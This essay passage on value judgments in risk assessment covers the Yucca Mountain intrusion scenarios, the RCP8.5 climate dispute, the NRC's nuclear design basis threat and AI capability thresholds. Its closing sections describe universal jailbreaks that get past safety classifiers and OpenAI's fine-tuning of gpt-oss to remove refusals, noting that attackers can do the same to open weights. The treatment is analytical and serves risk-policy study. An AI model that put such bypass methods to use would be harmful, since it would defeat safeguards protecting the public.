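Some risk assessment researchers, including Brian MacGillivray, still defend the value-free ideal. In *Inductive risk, science, and values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright concede that his criticisms succeed against some versions of the argument, but maintain that no formal method or general rule can resolve the trade-offs. I think the size of the problem varies a lot. With a century of records on a river, such choices might change the estimated chance of a flood by only a small factor, and Jeffrey's division of labour would be good enough.

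It does worse when experts disagree widely. Suppose three equally qualified experts put the annual chance of the $10 billion disaster at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. The ordinary average is

(0.01 + 0.0001 + 0.000001) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0034, or about 1 in 300.

The arithmetic mean of the three estimates is above 1 in 1,000, so officials should buy the precaution. The geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes the cube root, is 1 in 10,000, so they shouldn't. Statisticians have arguments for both methods, but no fact about the disaster determines which to use.

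The experts could instead follow Jeffrey's advice and report all three numbers, which is more honest than hiding the disagreement. But the officials then have to decide how seriously to take one pessimist, which is the question of how much evidence is enough. Someone also had to choose which experts to ask.

Jeffrey's reply can still hold without an agreed probability if break-even analysis gives the same answer for every credible estimate. Here the answer changes with the estimate, so officials have to make a judgment about the evidence, and it is better if they know they are making one.

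### Who will drill into Yucca Mountain?

Experts sometimes decline to give any number. In 1987, Congress directed the US Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a site for burying the country's most radioactive waste. Some of the waste would remain dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and someone might drill into it in that time.

The Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* recounts concerns in government that the repository might not meet some of the existing general standards. In 1992, Congress told the EPA to write new ones for this site, "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. It asked the Academy, among other things, whether anyone could make scientifically supportable predictions of how likely people were to break into the repository over 10,000 years.

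The National Academy of Sciences' *Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) concluded that science could not predict how likely people were to break into a repository in the far future. It was much more confident about geology and climate, and thought scientists could put bounds on the effects of earthquakes, volcanoes and climate change for about a million years. For volcanoes, one researcher had suggested that a probability of 1 in 100 million a year, or about 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, might be low enough to neglect.

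The committee had good records of past drilling in the area but doubted that they were relevant to future human behaviour. A century earlier, nobody had the technology to pump water from such depths at Yucca Mountain. Nobody could know what future people would drill for, or whether they would explore with remote sensors instead. Guards might keep people away for a few centuries. Warning signs might last longer, but they could attract curious people once everyone had forgotten what the site was.

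A strict follower of Jeffrey could still have pressed each committee member for a probability, but we would have learned about the members from their answers and very little about the drillers.

The committee recommended assuming that intrusion happens and calculating the consequences, rather than ignoring it. In its example, someone uses present-day technology to drill one borehole through a waste canister to the groundwater below, and doesn't seal it properly. The committee recommended that the resulting risk be no higher than the limit for an undisturbed repository. It admitted that one can always imagine something worse, such as several boreholes, but preferred the simplest case that would test the repository.

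The committee left out deliberate intrusion for a different reason. The waste has potential value as fuel, so the committee thought people might well dig it up on purpose. But it considered it "presumptuous" to try to protect future societies from risks they consciously take. This is a judgment about duty, since the committee excluded a scenario it thought might be likely. The argument seems more convincing for a society that knowingly mines the waste than for a hostile group that steals it, because that group's victims wouldn't have chosen the risk. The committee mentioned this kind of malicious intrusion and set it aside too.

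### Why the committee left the scenario to a rule

Contaminated groundwater harms people only if they use it. To calculate the risk, someone must therefore assume where future people will live, what they will eat and whether they will drink from wells. The committee called these assumptions an exposure scenario and said it knew of no scientific method for choosing one. It recommended that the EPA choose through rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments before issuing a final rule.

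The committee's reasons had as much to do with trust as with knowledge. If the Department of Energy, which would be applying for the licence, wrote the scenario, people would suspect it of picking one that gave the result it wanted. A scenario set by the regulator in an open process might look like a fair test. The committee opposed using many scenarios, because the regulator and the applicant would then seem to be claiming that they had covered every reasonable future. It also didn't want knowledge of the exposure assumptions to influence the choice of the risk limit.

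The committee found it hard to stay out of the decision. It described two possible scenarios. One uses the soil, water and terrain to estimate where farmers are likely to live. The other assumes that a subsistence farmer lives where the accessible groundwater is most contaminated, drinks that water and grows all their food with it. A substantial majority of the committee thought the EPA should propose something like the first.

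One member, the nuclear engineer Thomas Pigford, dissented. *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain Health* (1995) reports his account. According to Pigford, calculations showed doses of about 1 rem a year, 33 to 100 times the 10 to 30 millirem that would normally be acceptable. He said the committee then discussed how the standard would affect the project. This is one member's account, and the chair, Robert Fri, gave his own view of Pigford's objections in an appendix. If Pigford was right, the committee considered the effect on the project when discussing a choice it had called political. Fri admits in his preface to the National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) that there is "no sharp dividing line between science and policy".

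The regulators then wrote the scenario into law. Under the EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), the EPA sets the standard, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses it in licensing, and the Department of Energy must show that it can comply. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the department must assume that people exploring for groundwater will drill once through a decayed waste package into the aquifer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's matching *Human intrusion scenario* specifies that the drillers use techniques now common in the region and don't seal the hole carefully. Under the same text, the department must also assume that no solid particles of waste fall into the hole.

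The EPA combined worst-case and plausible assumptions for the undisturbed repository. Its hypothetical person lives above the most contaminated groundwater outside the controlled area around the site, but has the diet and lifestyle of the present residents of nearby Amargosa Valley.

The EPA applied its dose limit for 10,000 years, although the Academy's committee had found no scientific basis for stopping there and thought the greatest risk might come much later. In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled that this was inconsistent with the Academy's recommendation, which Congress had required the agency to follow. In 2008, the EPA added a limit of 100 millirem a year for the period from 10,000 to one million years. The limit for the first 10,000 years is 15 millirem a year, so people living after that may receive almost seven times as much radiation. The committee had mentioned the principle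 that future generations should face no greater risk than people would accept today, but said that whether to adopt it was a matter for social judgment.

Rulemaking produced a written list of assumptions that people could comment on before the rule was final and challenge in court afterwards, but it didn't make these choices scientific.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

Politicians may also object to a scenario that scientists developed and agencies already use. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that criticised federal agencies for using a climate scenario called RCP8.5. This is the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011, and the number refers to the extra heating of the planet by 2100, in watts per square metre. According to the order, the scenario rests on "highly unlikely assumptions", such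 as coal use that exceeds estimates of recoverable coal.

This criticism has good scientific support. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to describing RCP8.5 as "business as usual", pointing out that reaching it would generally require about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, said in 2021 that recent changes in the energy sector made such high emissions unlikely.

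On the other side, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues argued in 2020 that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1% and was still useful for planning up to the middle of the century. But a good match in the first fifteen years is weak evidence about the end of the century, including coal use in the 2090s, because the four pathways hadn't moved far apart by 2020.

A better defence is that emissions aren't the only uncertainty, since warming also depends on how strongly the climate responds and how much carbon the land and oceans release or absorb. For the last two decades of this century, the IPCC's 2021 report gave a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C of warming for a middle pathway, and 3.3 to 5.7°C for the successor to RCP8.5. Because the two ranges overlap slightly, a planner who thinks RCP8.5's coal assumptions are absurd still can't dismiss all of the warming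 in studies that use it, though most of the higher range looks much less likely.

The right scenario also depends on what an agency is using it for. Engineers designing a sea barrier to last a century have reason to check how it would perform under an unlikely amount of warming if its failure would be ruinous. Economists estimating the benefits of an emissions rule will probably overstate them if they treat RCP8.5 as what will happen without the rule.

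The White House's criticism doesn't separate these uses. The order correctly warns that presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading. But it also says that agencies used RCP8.5 to assess the effects of a "higher" warming scenario, and calling a scenario "higher" isn't the same as calling it likely. The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), criticizes agencies for relying on RCP8.5 to justify policies that "hamper the American energy industry". The cost to energy companies is relevant to how much protection is worth buying, but it isn't evidence of how much coal people will burn.

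The requirements in the executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (Federal Register, 2025) are milder than its criticism suggests. Agencies must be transparent about the assumptions behind their scenarios and how likely they are. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which supports the order, also stressed in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* that the order tells agencies to consider dissenting views and protect employees who hold them.

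Critics were more worried about who would enforce the order. Jules Barbati-Dajches of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called it a smoke screen for a political agenda. The order allows political appointees to "correct" scientific findings, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump moves to rewrite the rules of science*, which summarises a New York Times report. The article also reports that more than 6,000 scientists, academics and physicians signed a letter of protest.

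### When is political correction proper?

Elected politicians have a good claim to decide how much evidence is enough, how much protection to buy and who must provide it. One of the order's own examples shows this. The National Marine Fisheries Service had assessed the danger that lobster fishing posed to endangered right whales, and given the whales the benefit of the doubt where the evidence was uncertain. In 2023, a federal appeals court overturned the assessment. It held that Congress had told the Service to work out what was likely, and that the Service couldn't add a presumption in favour of the worst case on its own authority. The court didn't find that the whales were safe, and Congress can still give them the benefit of the doubt by statute.

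Winning an election doesn't give anyone better information about whether a scenario is possible. A politician may still notice a factual mistake, and the coal assumptions in the climate scenario RCP8.5 deserved criticism regardless of who raised it. But the way to correct such a mistake is to publish the evidence and have it checked by people whose jobs don't depend on the politician.

Suppose a minister thinks her country spends too much on flood defences. She is entitled to announce that it will now protect towns against a flood with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance instead of one with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Voters can see the change and object. She should not save the same money by telling the hydrologists to report that the larger flood is impossible, because then nobody could tell what risk the country was running.

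If Douglas is right, a politician could reply that the hydrologists' estimate already contains value judgments, and that she has as much right as they do to make them. This reply has some merit. The Red Book recommends setting general rules for such judgments before anyone knows which result they will give in a particular case. Changing one estimate after seeing that it supports an unwelcome policy is much harder to defend.

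By this standard, the order's requirement to disclose assumptions and likelihoods is proper, provided officials apply it to reassuring scenarios as well as alarming ones. For example, an agency that assumed coal use would collapse by 2040 should have to disclose that assumption.

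## Who sets the threat that nuclear plants must defend against?

Disclosing assumptions is harder when the scenario is an attack, because attackers can read them too. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency headed by five commissioners, sets the design basis threat, which is the attack a nuclear plant must be able to stop. It specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, and keeps most of these details secret. The plant's owner then writes a security plan explaining how it would stop the attackers, hires private guards and submits the plan to the NRC for approval. The plan is much like a safety case whose scope the regulator has set.

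NRC inspectors test the plan with mock attacks. As GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) explains, the mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and explosives in the design basis threat. A plant could therefore win every mock attack and still be helpless against a weapon that isn't on the list. (By 2006 the commissioners had approved harder mock attacks, but only for plants that volunteered after clearly winning the first two.)

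The NRC issued its first design basis threat in the late 1970s. It added a vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. It revised the threat again in April 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. GAO's auditors read the secret drafts of the 2003 revision and saw what changed at each stage.

### From intelligence to a draft

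The NRC doesn't gather its own intelligence. Its threat assessment staff read reports from intelligence and law enforcement agencies and normally summarise them for the commissioners twice a year. Very little of this material concerned nuclear plants, and most terrorist attacks had happened abroad, so the staff had to judge what attacks such as bombings in countries at war implied about American reactors.

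In 1999 the staff began developing a screening process to make these judgments more consistent. They applied it to "adversary characteristics", such as a type of weapon or a way of getting into a site. The first screen removed any characteristic that was already in the design basis threat, or that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining characteristic, the staff asked who had used it, how often and against what kind of target, and how easily someone could buy it. They also considered where it had been used, because they thought terrorists would find it harder to organise and stay hidden in the United States than in a country with an insurgency.

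The staff chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because they thought the authorities would be more likely to discover a larger group before it struck. They also concluded that several cells working together, as on 11 September, would not necessarily attack a single plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting this, but they stressed how uncertain the size of an attack was. The staff's conclusion is a weak reason for leaving out an attack by several cells on one plant, since it allows that such an attack might happen.

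GAO considered the process generally logical and well defined, but the staff relied heavily on past attacks. For example, they recommended leaving out infiltration by air because terrorists had rarely used it against fixed sites. The first screen also went beyond assessing the threat, because the staff could drop a weapon that seemed like one an army would use before anyone asked how likely a terrorist was to have it.

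### The industry's objections

In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to plant owners, other federal agencies, the governments of affected states and the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the nuclear industry. It asked the industry what private guards could reasonably defend against and how much the new defences would cost. The institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, to several weapons, and to the "active violent insider", an employee who joins in the attack.

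The institute gave three reasons for assuming a smaller bomb: the larger one was improbable, the police would probably detect it, and some plants didn't have enough land to keep vehicles far enough away. The shortage of land may be a good reason to treat those plants differently, but it isn't evidence of what terrorists can build. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed. They explained that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the original one, and that including one would not be reasonable or practical.

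The institute said that one of the weapons would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. It estimated that defending against another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site initially, plus up to $2 million a year afterward. Across the 65 sites, that is $65 million to $455 million, plus up to $130 million a year. The institute put the cost of all security improvements since 11 September at over $1.2 billion, so defending against this one weapon could have added substantially to the total, though the industry had an interest in high estimates. The staff dropped several of the weapons the institute had objected to, reasoning that attackers had rarely used them in armed assaults, or that terrorists had seldom used them even though they were widely available.

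The staff didn't give the industry everything it wanted. They kept the violent insider, despite an estimate that the extra personnel would cost $5 million per site per year. They also kept a weapon that their analysis found terrorists had used extensively worldwide since the 1970s.

GAO found that the process created the opportunity for the industry to influence the staff's reading of the intelligence, and the appearance that it had, but GAO did not claim to have proved such influence. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of how reasonable the required defences were, and from discussions inside the agency. They said the staff had analysed intelligence and collected comments at the same time to finish sooner after the attacks.

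GAO's strongest evidence is that the staff made changes the industry had recommended even though the intelligence had not changed. The NRC could still be right, because people can reread the same reports and honestly reach a different conclusion. But the staff said they chose the smaller bomb partly because the larger one was impractical to defend against. They were therefore both estimating the threat and deciding how much protection to require, and they gave the commissioners a single recommendation that combined the two.

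### The commissioners' vote

The commissioners made the final decision by majority vote in April 2003. They accepted most of the staff's recommendations, including the number of attackers and the smaller bomb, but removed two weapons that the staff had concluded terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, though nobody had used it in an attack there. The other was readily available and appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

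The document summarising the decision gave no reason for removing them. The commissioners' written votes and their interviews with GAO gave several:

- One commissioner thought the weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, which plants don't have to defend against.
- Another agreed that the threat had grown, but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably be expected to face such weapons.
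- A commissioner who wanted to keep both weapons told GAO that he considered the defence against one of them affordable.

These arguments are mostly about who should defend the plant and at what cost. In GAO's account, no commissioner argued that terrorists couldn't get the weapons.

Some of their other changes did rest on claims of fact. They reduced the weight of equipment and explosives that each attacker could carry, and three of them wanted more study of whether a heavier load would slow the attackers down. They kept the insider but added that background checks, drug tests and psychological evaluations could make one less likely. (Some AI companies have gone further and left certain insiders out of the attackers their security must stop.)

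GAO agreed that the commissioners were entitled to decide what a private guard force can reasonably face, but objected that they had no stated criteria for deciding. They had not said whether cost counted or how much police help to expect, and they had not agreed on a definition of an enemy of the United States. They had asked the NRC's lawyers to write a paper on the definition for them to approve. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but the commissioners never had a version to approve.

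The NRC replied that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion, and that their votes already explained their reasons. GAO was asking for general factors and some account of how to weigh them, which would be much less restrictive than a fixed spending limit. The worry about discretion is understandable for a limit of, say, $5 million per site, because the commissioners might have had to ignore a cheap and devastating weapon if the defence cost $6 million. But when commissioners give different reasons in separate votes, the staff can't tell from those votes which weapons to recommend next time.

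One commissioner suggested instead putting the larger vehicle bomb on the list and exempting plants that lacked the land to defend against it. Those plants would only have had to stop a smaller bomb. The list would have described the threat more accurately, and the exemptions would have shown the government which sites needed outside help, though the exempt plants would have been no safer.

### The Energy Department's stricter threat

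The Department of Energy sets a separate design basis threat for its own nuclear sites. For sites where the danger is sabotage that releases radioactive material, the department and the NRC used similar intelligence about the size of terrorist cells and vehicle bombs. But the department's threat included weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's did not. The NRC staff had considered some of the same weapons but removed them while drafting. Including them would have required plants to take substantial additional security measures.

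The department has an even stricter threat for sites that hold nuclear weapons or the material to make them. The NRC told GAO that comparing these sites with power plants isn't valid. A stolen nuclear weapon could do far more harm, and thieves have to fight their way out of a site as well as in, while suicidal saboteurs only need to get in. That is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why the two agencies set different threats for sabotage, where GAO considered the facilities comparable.

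The difference probably reflects who has to provide the protection more than what terrorists can do. The government pays for security at its own sites, while businesses run most power plants. GAO did not examine how well the department's sites could defend against their stricter threat, so the longer list may not have made them safer.

### Whose job is it to stop an enemy?

Under a 1967 federal regulation, nuclear plants do not have to protect against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. NRC officials told GAO that the regulation was meant to address the possibility of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida.

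Officials therefore wrote this exclusion because they thought such an attack was possible. Without making the attack any less likely, the exclusion made the government responsible for stopping it instead of the plant's owner. This makes sense for an air raid, since few people would want a power company to own anti-aircraft missiles. The law also limits what private guards can do. In 2003 the commissioners supported a clarification that plants don't have to "defeat" attackers, because that might require offensive tactics that private guards may not legally use. Plants only have to stop attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment.

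The exclusion is harder to apply to terrorists. The words "other person" could cover al Qaeda, but the NRC didn't use them to excuse plants from defending against it. The Nuclear Energy Institute argued instead that certain weapons, and the larger vehicle bomb, were signs of an enemy of the United States. That test depends on what attackers carry rather than who they are. If an army and a terrorist cell could both get one of these weapons, a plant wouldn't have to stop either of them from attacking with it. The terrorist attack would be dropped from the list of threats even though no one had found it unlikely.

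The NRC later said that the regulation was meant to exclude attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. This is clearer, but it excludes fewer attacks as weapons spread from armies to small groups, so someone has to keep checking which attacks it still excludes.

The exclusion also leaves a gap unless the government takes on the duty. The Department of Homeland Security had begun reviewing the security of nuclear plants "outside the fence", where the owners have no control, and had completed 14 reviews by December 2005. The NRC coordinates with other agencies, but it has no authority over the Air Force.

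### Congress, the courts and attack from the air

After the 2003 revision, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, sued the NRC for changing the threat without the public procedure that a new rule requires. The case became moot when the NRC agreed to hold a rulemaking. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress also directed the NRC to revise the threat by rulemaking and to consider, among other factors, the events of 11 September, suicide attacks and attacks by several coordinated teams. Congress also listed attack from the air, but only required the NRC to "consider" it.

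The NRC issued the new rule in March 2007. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), it covered attacks by multiple groups through multiple entry points, attackers willing to kill or be killed, bombs carried by boat and cyberattacks. It did not cover attacks from the air. The secret 2003 version had already covered suicidal attackers and waterborne assault, so those parts were new only to the public.

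In 2003 the NRC's commissioners said that private guards cannot reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, and that stopping an airborne attack was primarily the federal government's responsibility. They could hardly have argued that such an attack was unforeseeable, since the planners of the 11 September attacks had originally considered nuclear plants as targets, as GAO noted from the 9/11 Commission's report.

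The two groups sued again, joined by New York State and supported by California. They argued in their Public Citizen brief that the scope of the design basis threat should not depend on what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. This argument has some merit, because a plant's owner can do more than hire guards. Guards can't stop an airliner, but the owner could, for example, separate the backup pumps so that one crash is less likely to destroy them all. The NRC did require plants to take readily available measures to limit the consequences of an air attack, but it kept these outside the design basis threat.

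In July 2009 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for the NRC in *Public Citizen v. NRC*. Hall (2009) wrote the majority opinion, and another judge dissented in part. Courthouse News reported that the court accepted the NRC's position on private guards and held that the "adequate protection" the law requires is not "absolute protection". The court held that the NRC could lawfully leave air attacks out, and it didn't need to find such attacks unlikely to reach that conclusion.

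GAO has since marked both of its recommendations about the threat process as implemented. The first was to stop the threat assessment staff from handling the industry's comments. GAO reported that, under the new arrangement, those staff give senior managers an initial assessment before dealing with any comments, which another branch evaluates first. This is most of what the first recommendation asked for.

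The second recommendation was that the NRC develop explicit criteria for excluding a characteristic, either because it is typical of an enemy or because private guards could not reasonably be expected to face it. GAO closed the recommendation, citing the 2007 rule's additions and the clarification about foreign militaries. Its explanation includes no criteria for what private guards can reasonably face, although the NRC left out air attacks on that ground. Based on public information, the NRC seems to have carried out about half of the recommendation.

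### The 2026 proposal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) set permanent rules similar to the security measures the agency had imposed by order after 11 September. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to revise its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". The agency's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in June 2026, would change what plants must do about the design basis threat but announces no change to the threat itself.

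Plants must currently protect against significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they could choose instead to prevent any release of radioactive material above certain dose limits. The NRC would drop its minimum of ten armed responders per site and cut the required tactical drills from four a year to two. With the commissioners' prior approval, a plant could rely entirely on police or other outside armed responders. Some spent fuel storage facilities could switch to rules that don't require defending against the design basis threat, because the NRC considers fuel in dry casks less dangerous than an operating reactor. The NRC estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for the industry.

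The NRC would require "reasonable assurance" of protection instead of "high assurance". This is probably a smaller change than it sounds, because the commissioners decided in 2016 that the two were functionally equivalent.

NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal would focus on credible risks "without compromising security", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes*. Existing plants that comply with the current rules could carry on as they are. Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied in the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the aim was simply to save the owners money. He said that plants would no longer have to prevent some attacks that release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and that local police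 have other priorities and too little training. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (September 2026), he compared the agency's approach to that of the day before the September 11 attacks.

Lyman has long campaigned for stronger plant security, but the proposal does fit poorly with the commissioners' reasoning in 2003. They kept the list of threats short partly because there are limits to what private guards can do. If a plant could replace its guards with police, that reason would no longer apply to it, but the list would stay the same.

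The Union of Concerned Scientists also reports that the NRC has eliminated its Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response. That office included both the threat assessment staff and the branch that took over the first review of industry comments, so the reform that GAO recorded may have changed or ended.

The proposal was probably not yet final in October 2026, when the NRC described a different rule as "the first major change" to its reactor regulations since the president's order. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* also reports a commissioner's complaint that the agency was losing its most experienced people. The process needs experienced staff because it depends so much on judgment.

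### What the public couldn't see

In 2006 the public could read that plants had to stop "several" well-trained attackers with hand-carried weapons, possibly helped by an insider. The exact number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the list of weapons were secret, as were the plants' security plans and the results of mock attacks.

There was a good reason for this secrecy, but it didn't affect everyone equally. The industry and state governments saw the January 2003 draft, and the industry could estimate the cost of defending against each weapon. People living beside a plant couldn't object to the removal of two weapons because they didn't know those weapons had been on the list. Even in the later rulemaking, the public could comment only on a less detailed version.

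GAO's auditors, who had much more access, compared the January draft with the staff's final recommendations and with what the commissioners approved. People outside the government know from that comparison that two weapons in the draft were later removed. The NRC had blacked out passages that came from other agencies, but all but one of the agencies it asked let GAO read them. GAO then wrote a classified report and a public one, which explained what had gone wrong without naming the weapons.

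GAO's auditors also watched three NRC mock-attack inspections at two plants. During a safety check in one inspection, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets the attackers would go for that evening. The NRC changed its procedures for these checks. GAO could recommend such improvements, but it couldn't order the NRC to put a weapon back on the list.

Congress and the courts had more power over procedure. A House subcommittee chairman requested the GAO report, and the 2005 law required a public rulemaking. Mondaq's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* recounts an earlier case in which the NRC argued that sensitive security issues did not belong in a public environmental review, and the appeals court rejected that argument. These actions made the NRC explain more of its reasoning in public, but no public evidence shows that any of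 them restored either of the two weapons.

Outside experts with security clearances could check the list of threats without publishing it. The NRC already has a standing group of experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, that reviews reactor safety. But in November 2026 the agency said the committee's reviews do not cover threat assessment, physical security or mock attacks, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

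## How do threat models shape AI risk thresholds?

In nuclear security, the regulator describes an attack and then tests the guards against it. AI developers usually publish a threshold for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. That threshold depends on assumptions about how many people would try, how skilled they are and how many people they could kill, and readers often have to work out those assumptions for themselves.

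In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, such as a limit on how much a model may raise the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. Ideally, a regulator would set the risk threshold, because the public bears the harm. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could lead to that harm and estimate the risk at different levels of ability. The level at which the estimate exceeds the limit becomes the capability threshold, and testers check each new model against it.

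Analysts therefore estimate the risk in advance, and the people deciding on a release look mainly at test results. Koessler and colleagues thought risk estimates should inform the capability threshold but were too unreliable to dictate it. The drawback is that a mistake in the threat model carries over to every AI model the company tests against the threshold.

A risk limit also has to match the range of threats it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the previous total of 90. An AI company that applied such a combined limit separately to each of three scenarios would allow about three times as much total risk.

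In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a model's ability could lead to large-scale harm, and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance if attackers couldn't get hold of the model.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A very simple risk model for deliberate attacks is

added deaths a year = attempts a year × rise in success rate × deaths per success.

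The rise in success rate is the difference that the AI model makes. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| | Mild assumptions | Severe assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 5 | 50 |
| Rise in success rate | 0.1 percentage points | 0.9 percentage points |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Added deaths a year | 5 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 5 | 50 × 0.009 × 100,000 = 45,000 |

The AI model and its test scores are the same in both columns, but the second result is 9,000 times the first. The number of attempts accounts for a factor of 10, the success rate for 9, and the deaths per success for 100.

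To get a capability threshold, analysts run the calculation backwards. If the limit is 100 added deaths a year, then

largest allowed rise in success rate = 100 ÷ (attempts × deaths per success).

If attackers make 5 attempts and each success kills 1,000 people, the model is allowed to raise their success rate by up to 2 percentage points. If they make 50 attempts and each success kills 100,000, the limit falls to 0.002 points. A developer could therefore release a model that gives attackers a good deal of help under the first set of assumptions, but almost no useful help under the second.

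The stricter threshold is also impossible to test directly. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds without the AI model, an experiment would need a few hundred attempts with the model, and as many without it, to have a good chance of detecting a rise of 2 percentage points. Detecting a rise of 0.002 percentage points would take about 40 million of each. Weinberg had the same difficulty with his 8 billion mice.

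Developers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as written questions about why an experiment went wrong. They then have to assume how much a model with a given score raises the chance of a successful attack.

### Novices and trained groups

There are far more novices than trained biologists, but a trained group is more likely to succeed and may also gain more from the same model. If a model makes anyone 1.5 times as likely to succeed, a novice whose chance was 0.1% gains 0.05 percentage points, while a group whose chance was 10% gains 5 points, which is 100 times as much. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms for this reason. They point out that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be much worse than a 5% increase in the few deaths that sharks cause.

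The model may not help both groups equally. Experts already know much of what it could provide, but they are also better at noticing its errors.

Anthropic has separate chemical and biological thresholds for two kinds of attacker. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of one of Anthropic's decisions, explains the difference. A model with CB-1 capabilities can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise needed to make a new weapon. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

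Small changes in the description of the attacker can move the threshold. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, Anthropic's CB-2 definition used to be about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The revised definition requires that the model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, but going by that summary, a model that made an expert team much faster without replacing any of its experts could have met the old definition and would not meet the new one.

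Cyber thresholds vary in the same way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, compares several companies' thresholds. Amazon's threshold assumes a moderately skilled attacker with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, while Microsoft's most serious level covers both low-skilled attackers and well-resourced experts. Many thresholds don't specify whether testers should assess what a novice could do with the model or what an expert could. The paper also objects to undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which let the company decide afterwards what counts.

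### Can attackers get round the safeguards?

A model raises the success rate only if it helps the attacker. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. If these safeguards stopped nine in ten attackers in the severe column from getting help, the added deaths would fall from 45,000 a year to 4,500.

That is right only if each attacker has to defeat the safeguards alone. If one person finds a reliable way around them and publishes it, all 50 attempts get help again. This is one reason to focus on what Anthropic calls universal jailbreaks, which consistently extract long chains of dangerous information. Its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, focused on these jailbreaks rather than on hiding single facts that anyone can look up.

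Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can remove its tendency to refuse unsafe requests. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download it and train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI had first tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained one version to do well on biology with the help of a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles.

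Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good computing infrastructure and a budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The paper's title refers to the worst case, but these limits partly reflect what is plausible, since a government could spend much more. The limits are sensible because anyone who could build an equally good model wouldn't need OpenAI's. Wallace and colleagues also used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few attackers could match.

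An attacker who is skilled at training AI models may have no skill in biology. People have already published versions of other open models that no longer refuse requests. One capable team could do the same with gpt-oss, and novices anywhere could then download the result.

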